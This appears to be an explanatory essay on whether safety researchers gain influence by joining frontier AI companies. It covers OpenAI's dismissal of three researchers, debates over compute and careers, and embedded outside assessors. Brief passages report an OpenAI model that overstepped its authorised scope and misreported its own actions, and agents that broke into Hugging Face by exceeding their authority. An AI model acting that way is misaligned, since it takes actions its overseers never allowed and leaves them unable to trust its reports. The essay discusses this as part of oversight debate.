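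Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

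All three deny giving *The Information* the material for a September article about a supposedly less monitorable model design. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had also heard a rumour about a leaked board-level memo, but they say OpenAI never raised it with them.

OpenAI rejects the three fired employees' explanation. On October 9, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a company statement that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo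 from an unnamed research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter to bring in outside auditors, keep models monitorable and protect open discussion with outside researchers. METR declined to comment to NPR.

These accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could sincerely agree with the researchers about safety and still object to how they handled information, and the researchers could have broken a rule while acting in good faith. The accounts contradict each other most directly on the rules, which OpenAI calls clear and Korbak and colleagues describe as unfinished and changing, at least for the Hugging Face investigation. Dated copies of the policies would do much to settle this, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly which provisions it believes each person broke or what information was involved.

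Even a clear breach wouldn't show that it was the real reason for the dismissal. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded more than a year and a half earlier, Barnes said it was very plausible that basically everyone at these companies does things that technically count as leaking. A company that wants to get rid of somebody, she suggested, can then search that person's documents until it finds a violation. She was thinking of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed over an alleged leak, though she said she didn't know the details of his case. She also runs METR, whose dealings with OpenAI are part of the later dispute. She describes how such a dismissal could happen, but showing that it happened here would require comparing OpenAI's treatment of other employees. The researchers' suspicion would look much stronger if others handled information in the same way and kept their jobs,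 and weaker if OpenAI routinely dismisses people for such violations.

Whichever side is right, the case shows how much an adviser's position depends on the employer. Balesni believed that senior people supported his work, and Korbak's job required him to win an outside investigator's confidence. Neither man's standing protected him once OpenAI decided it no longer trusted him. An adviser has no independent claim to the role, and the employer decides what counts as a breach, how much to explain and when access ends.

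Korbak and Balesni also had to be open enough for outside evaluators to trust them and discreet enough for their employer to trust them. Clear written rules would make this far easier, and the letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without such rules, the remaining staff have to guess which conversations are safe. The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which nobody outside OpenAI can easily check. But even if every dismissal was justified, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, so the safest choice is to tell evaluators less.

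## Whether insider influence is a reason to join a frontier AI company

Nanda and Shah both took jobs at a frontier AI company and recommend such jobs to at least some people. Shah told 80,000 Hours, when Wiblin invited him to pitch DeepMind to potential recruits, that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in what happens technically to make AI systems safe. This is plausible, because only the company can change its models. Shah was describing the teams' combined effect, but someone choosing a job needs to know their marginal impact, the difference they would make by joining. That difference can be small even on a very influential team, if an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken the job.

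Engineers who can get a safety measure working in a product are probably harder to replace than researchers with one more idea. Shah was already looking for such people in late 2025, and in Shah and Farquhar (2026), *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the team's leaders write that they now focus more on "landing things in production". Yet Shah said that if he had to change careers, he would most like to score companies on their safety practices or help governance keep pace with AI, neither of which requires a job at an AI company.

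### Karnofsky's case for Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in early 2025 to advise it on risks from advanced AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded that July, he argues that only a company competing at the frontier can reduce risk in certain ways. He says such a company can make safety practices easy enough for rivals to copy. If its reputation for responsibility attracts recruits, rivals have to become more responsible to compete for them. It can also tell the world how the most powerful models behave.

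Critics reply that a safety-minded company at the frontier speeds up the race. Karnofsky thinks that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of other people want to race and would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI development to slow down but thinks this way of slowing it would do more harm than good.

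Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, and Wiblin put the family's stake in the company at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky says the concern about bias is legitimate and that people should judge his arguments rather than trust him. He also says his choice was unusual, because a nonprofit's great advantage is neutrality and nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. His reasons for joining therefore apply only partly to other people. His argument about the race depends on what rival companies' leaders privately want, and he admits he would look foolish if they were secretly hoping for a slowdown.

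He also says that companies generally want somebody doing good safety work, so when safety staff leave, they move people into safety from capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. If so, a new safety recruit may partly free a colleague to return to capabilities work. The recruit's contribution is then how much better they are at safety work than that colleague, minus any harm from the extra capabilities work. This could be large for someone with rare skills but close to zero otherwise. Nanda's advice to arrive with a plan helps here, because a candidate who knows what they want to do can ask who would do it if they didn't.

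### Ten people in a careless company

One more person should matter most where hardly anyone else is working on safety. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines such a company, which is in a great rush and pays only lip service to AI risk. Ten of its staff are seriously worried that its models will pursue goals nobody intended. They have little political capital, the goodwill and standing needed to get colleagues to accept burdensome measures. The company lets employees start things on their own initiative, but it reverses anything that makes a colleague's work harder. The ten can continue only as long as tolerating them is less trouble than firing them.

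Shlegeris thinks a thoughtful group could still reduce the danger substantially, and that ten people are much better than none. He expects them to have far more allies outside the company than inside, so he wants outsiders to prepare research that the ten could use on a small budget.

Several people who replied questioned how much computing power the ten could get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's total. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise the figure explained that a company might have about 1,000 researchers, so the ten would get 1% based on headcount alone. The commenter thought they might get somewhat more because many of their requests would be obviously reasonable. Shah also started from 1% but lowered it, partly because safety work needs less computing power than building more capable models.

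| Estimate | Share of computing power | Computing power per safety researcher, compared with the average researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount alone | 1% | the same |
| Shlegeris | 3% | 3 times as much |
| Shah | about 0.3% | about 0.3 times as much |

Shah's other reason for a lower estimate was that the ten people's work must be worth less to the company than their colleagues' work, or the colleagues would already be doing it. This resembles the efficient-market reasoning that Nanda later rejected, and it is the weaker part of Shah's estimate. But Shah didn't think the exact figure mattered much, because ten people could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

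Shah's main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don make anyone's workflow harder. Even asking a busy colleague for information adds to their work, he later explained, and information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people. In an edit to his comment, he conceded that one kind of check on the company's internal use of AI might cause so little trouble that the company would keep it. Another commenter thought he was generalising too much from Google, which has more complicated systems than most companies. A third agreed with Shah, arguing that colleagues who have just got something working have little reason to risk breaking it.

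Shah also doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much, although he thought a well-selected group might. One commenter agreed that some of the ten would need hustle and political savvy that few safety researchers have. Another warned that even then, the company might decide that people worried about misaligned AI cause constant problems. It might then stop hiring them, or move its most important work into a small, trusted group that excludes them.

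### Choosing between a careful and a careless company

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Shlegeris's scenario is a legitimate model but has to be weighed against other considerations. He said people often do better work among like-minded colleagues. He also fears that if more than half of the best safety people went to the worst companies, responsible companies would lose their recruiting advantage. His rule of thumb is that eight or nine of every ten talented safety-focused people should join the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two should go somewhere that needs them more. He thinks people who have tried the second option have tended to be disappointed.

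This advice would send most of the talent to companies like his own employer. However, a commenter on Shlegeris's essay who advises people thinking of leaving AI companies usually tells them to stay if the company has very few safety staff. The commenter thinks one more person adds much less at Anthropic, where many others are ready to put safety measures in place.

The two positions are compatible if enough people are available. If five careless companies each needed ten people, Karnofsky's rule would require a pool of 250 to 500 talented safety people, with the rest going to careful companies. With a much smaller pool, someone would have to decide whether the first few people at a careless company matter more than the next few at a careful one. Wiblin would first make sure that every company had at least a minimal group able to raise concerns.

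Nanda, who leads a research team at DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that his view is "somewhere in the middle". He wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but thinks many people would have little impact at a company with less interest in safety. He thinks a job at such a company requires organisational experience, initiative, ease with disagreement and independent thinking. He finds it "a bit hard" to maintain a very different perspective from the people around him, and can do it only with active effort. He says anyone who is no better at this than he is probably shouldn't take such a job.

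### The case against joining

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks this pull on people's judgement is a reason not to work at any frontier AI company. In Elmore (2025), *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she argues that one safety-minded person can't influence a company of 1,000 people that has investors to satisfy and a race to win. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she writes. She also thinks some people outside the companies keep quiet about the dangers because they hope to work at one later, and others because they trust friends who already do.

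Nanda's admission supports part of this. If a successful team leader has to work to hold a view his colleagues don't share, many recruits probably find it harder. The problem may also be harder to notice at a careful company, where colleagues' views are close enough to a newcomer's that a gradual shift feels like learning. But Nanda says he can resist the pull, and Elmore gives no examples of people whose judgement was corrupted by a job. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to her that his impression was not that corruption was inevitable. He thought the pressure to stay quiet was stronger among people seeking jobs in AI policy, and that experience at a company could give someone a better platform for discussing the risks.

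Reassurance from insiders is weak evidence, because people whose judgement has drifted would have trouble noticing. Another commenter, Jason, suggested that employees live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company, and publicly state in advance what would make them reconsider or leave. Their views might still change, sometimes for good reasons, but they could compare their new views with that earlier statement.

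The evidence is mixed on whether people who leave AI companies stay silent about their concerns. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, one commenter counted around six people who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when announcing their departure. Another had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought the companies weren't cautious enough, and said most hadn't directly criticised their former employers afterwards.

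Remmelt Ellen makes a different argument, which would apply even to someone whose judgement never changed. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, written around February 2024, he says that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. He adds that managers can order safety staff to do work they never signed up for, and that those who refuse can lose their jobs. He had heard third-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours getting Gemini ready for launch, but he couldn't confirm it.

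Employers can assign safety researchers to product work. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when an employer had misused this power, because a safety researcher working on a Gemini launch may be doing exactly what Shah hired them to do. Whether the safety team or the product managers chose the task is a better test than whether the task supports a launch.

On credibility, a commenter replied that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, someone less skilled and less motivated will take it, and the company will look almost as responsible as before. Ellen answered that this treats joining as a purely individual decision, and that if career advisers and the wider safety community together stopped endorsing these jobs, many more people might see the companies' work as harmful.

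The loss of credibility and the loss of safety work should be compared at the same scale, whether that is one person or many. One person who doesn't join deprives a company of very little credibility and, if replaceable, very little safety work. A mass departure would remove a lot of credibility, but the companies would also lose most of the people Shah calls the biggest force for technical safety. Elmore accepts the comparison at that scale, and expects that a mass departure would change almost nothing at the companies while making the movement outside clearer and stronger. Karnofsky also thinks the race would continue at nearly the same speed. Elmore and Karnofsky mainly disagree about whether safety-minded staff are achieving anything that would stop if they left.

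80,000 Hours, which published the interviews with Nanda, Shah and Karnofsky, has taken a side in this dispute by listing jobs at AI companies on its job board. A staff member also told Ellen that even roles outside safety can be the best career step for some readers. In 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, Zvi Mowshowitz opposes working at AI companies except in some safety roles.

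### Two decisions at OpenAI

Elmore cites OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams as proof that they were expendable. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, set up to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. About half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total computing budget never came close to 20%. Less than a year after the promise, OpenAI disbanded the team when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1% or 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

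It was never clear what the 20% meant. According to a source cited by Quartz, OpenAI hadn't specified whether the team would get 20% in each of four years or 5% a year, adding up to 20%. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay recalled that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured when it made it. If the promise meant 5% of the 2023 total each year, and OpenAI's computing power tripled annually, the team would have been owed about 1.7% of the total after one year and 0.6% after two. On this reading, OpenAI promised much less than it seemed to, and it also fell short by less.

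Staff persuasion may have helped to win the promise, since Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, but it didn't get the team its chips. The team had no clear rule to appeal to, and outsiders couldn't see what it received. The press reports that might have put pressure on OpenAI came only after the team was gone. If the *New Yorker*'s figure is right, Shlegeris's 3% looks optimistic, because a team with a public promise and very senior leaders got less than he imagines for ten people with little political capital.

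In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of what it was authorised to do and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

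Staff clearly contributed to OpenAI's decision to cancel the model. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. But Jain said the model fell short of company standards, which suggests that the researchers could cite a rule. If OpenAI set that standard before it saw the results, the researchers may not have had to do much persuading. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases, which fits this explanation, although safety staff may have helped to write those requirements.

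Outside pressure probably mattered too. The break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier had shown what OpenAI's agents could do when they exceeded their authority. State officials had also imposed conditions when they let OpenAI restructure. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), one condition requires directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since few customers want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

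Keeping the promise to the Superalignment team would have taken scarce chips away from other work for years, whereas shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up one launch. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). The Astra decision is therefore good evidence that safety concerns can stop a release, but weaker evidence that staff could win a lasting share of the company's resources. It didn't protect individual researchers either, since news of the three dismissals broke three days after the decision.

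In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

### Outside experts with inside access

Shah thinks some of the people who check a company's judgement could work outside it. When Wiblin suggested that good rules can't replace wise, well-motivated people in charge, Shah mostly agreed, but told 80,000 Hours that those people could be third-party auditors. They could spend a long time learning the details and wouldn't have the same biases as employees. Wiblin compared this to central banks, whose experts monitor commercial banks' books and talk to the banks constantly. Shah said that was almost exactly what he wanted, though in December 2025 he wasn't sure it was politically possible. He also warned that some information, such as tests of whether a model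 can help build weapons of mass destruction, is too dangerous to share with evaluators whose security is worse than Google's.

Less than a year later, two companies introduced embedded assessors, outside evaluators who examine a company's models and safety practices from inside it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and likened them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently but work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

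Assessors like these avoid some of the problems that Elmore and Ellen describe. The company doesn't employ them, so it can't order them to work on a product, and they can publish criticism that an employee might only put in a memo. But they still face some pressure on their judgement, because they spend their days among the company's staff and depend on its goodwill for access, which they have by agreement rather than through legal powers like those of bank examiners. They also need employees to answer their questions frankly, which was part of Korbak's job at OpenAI.
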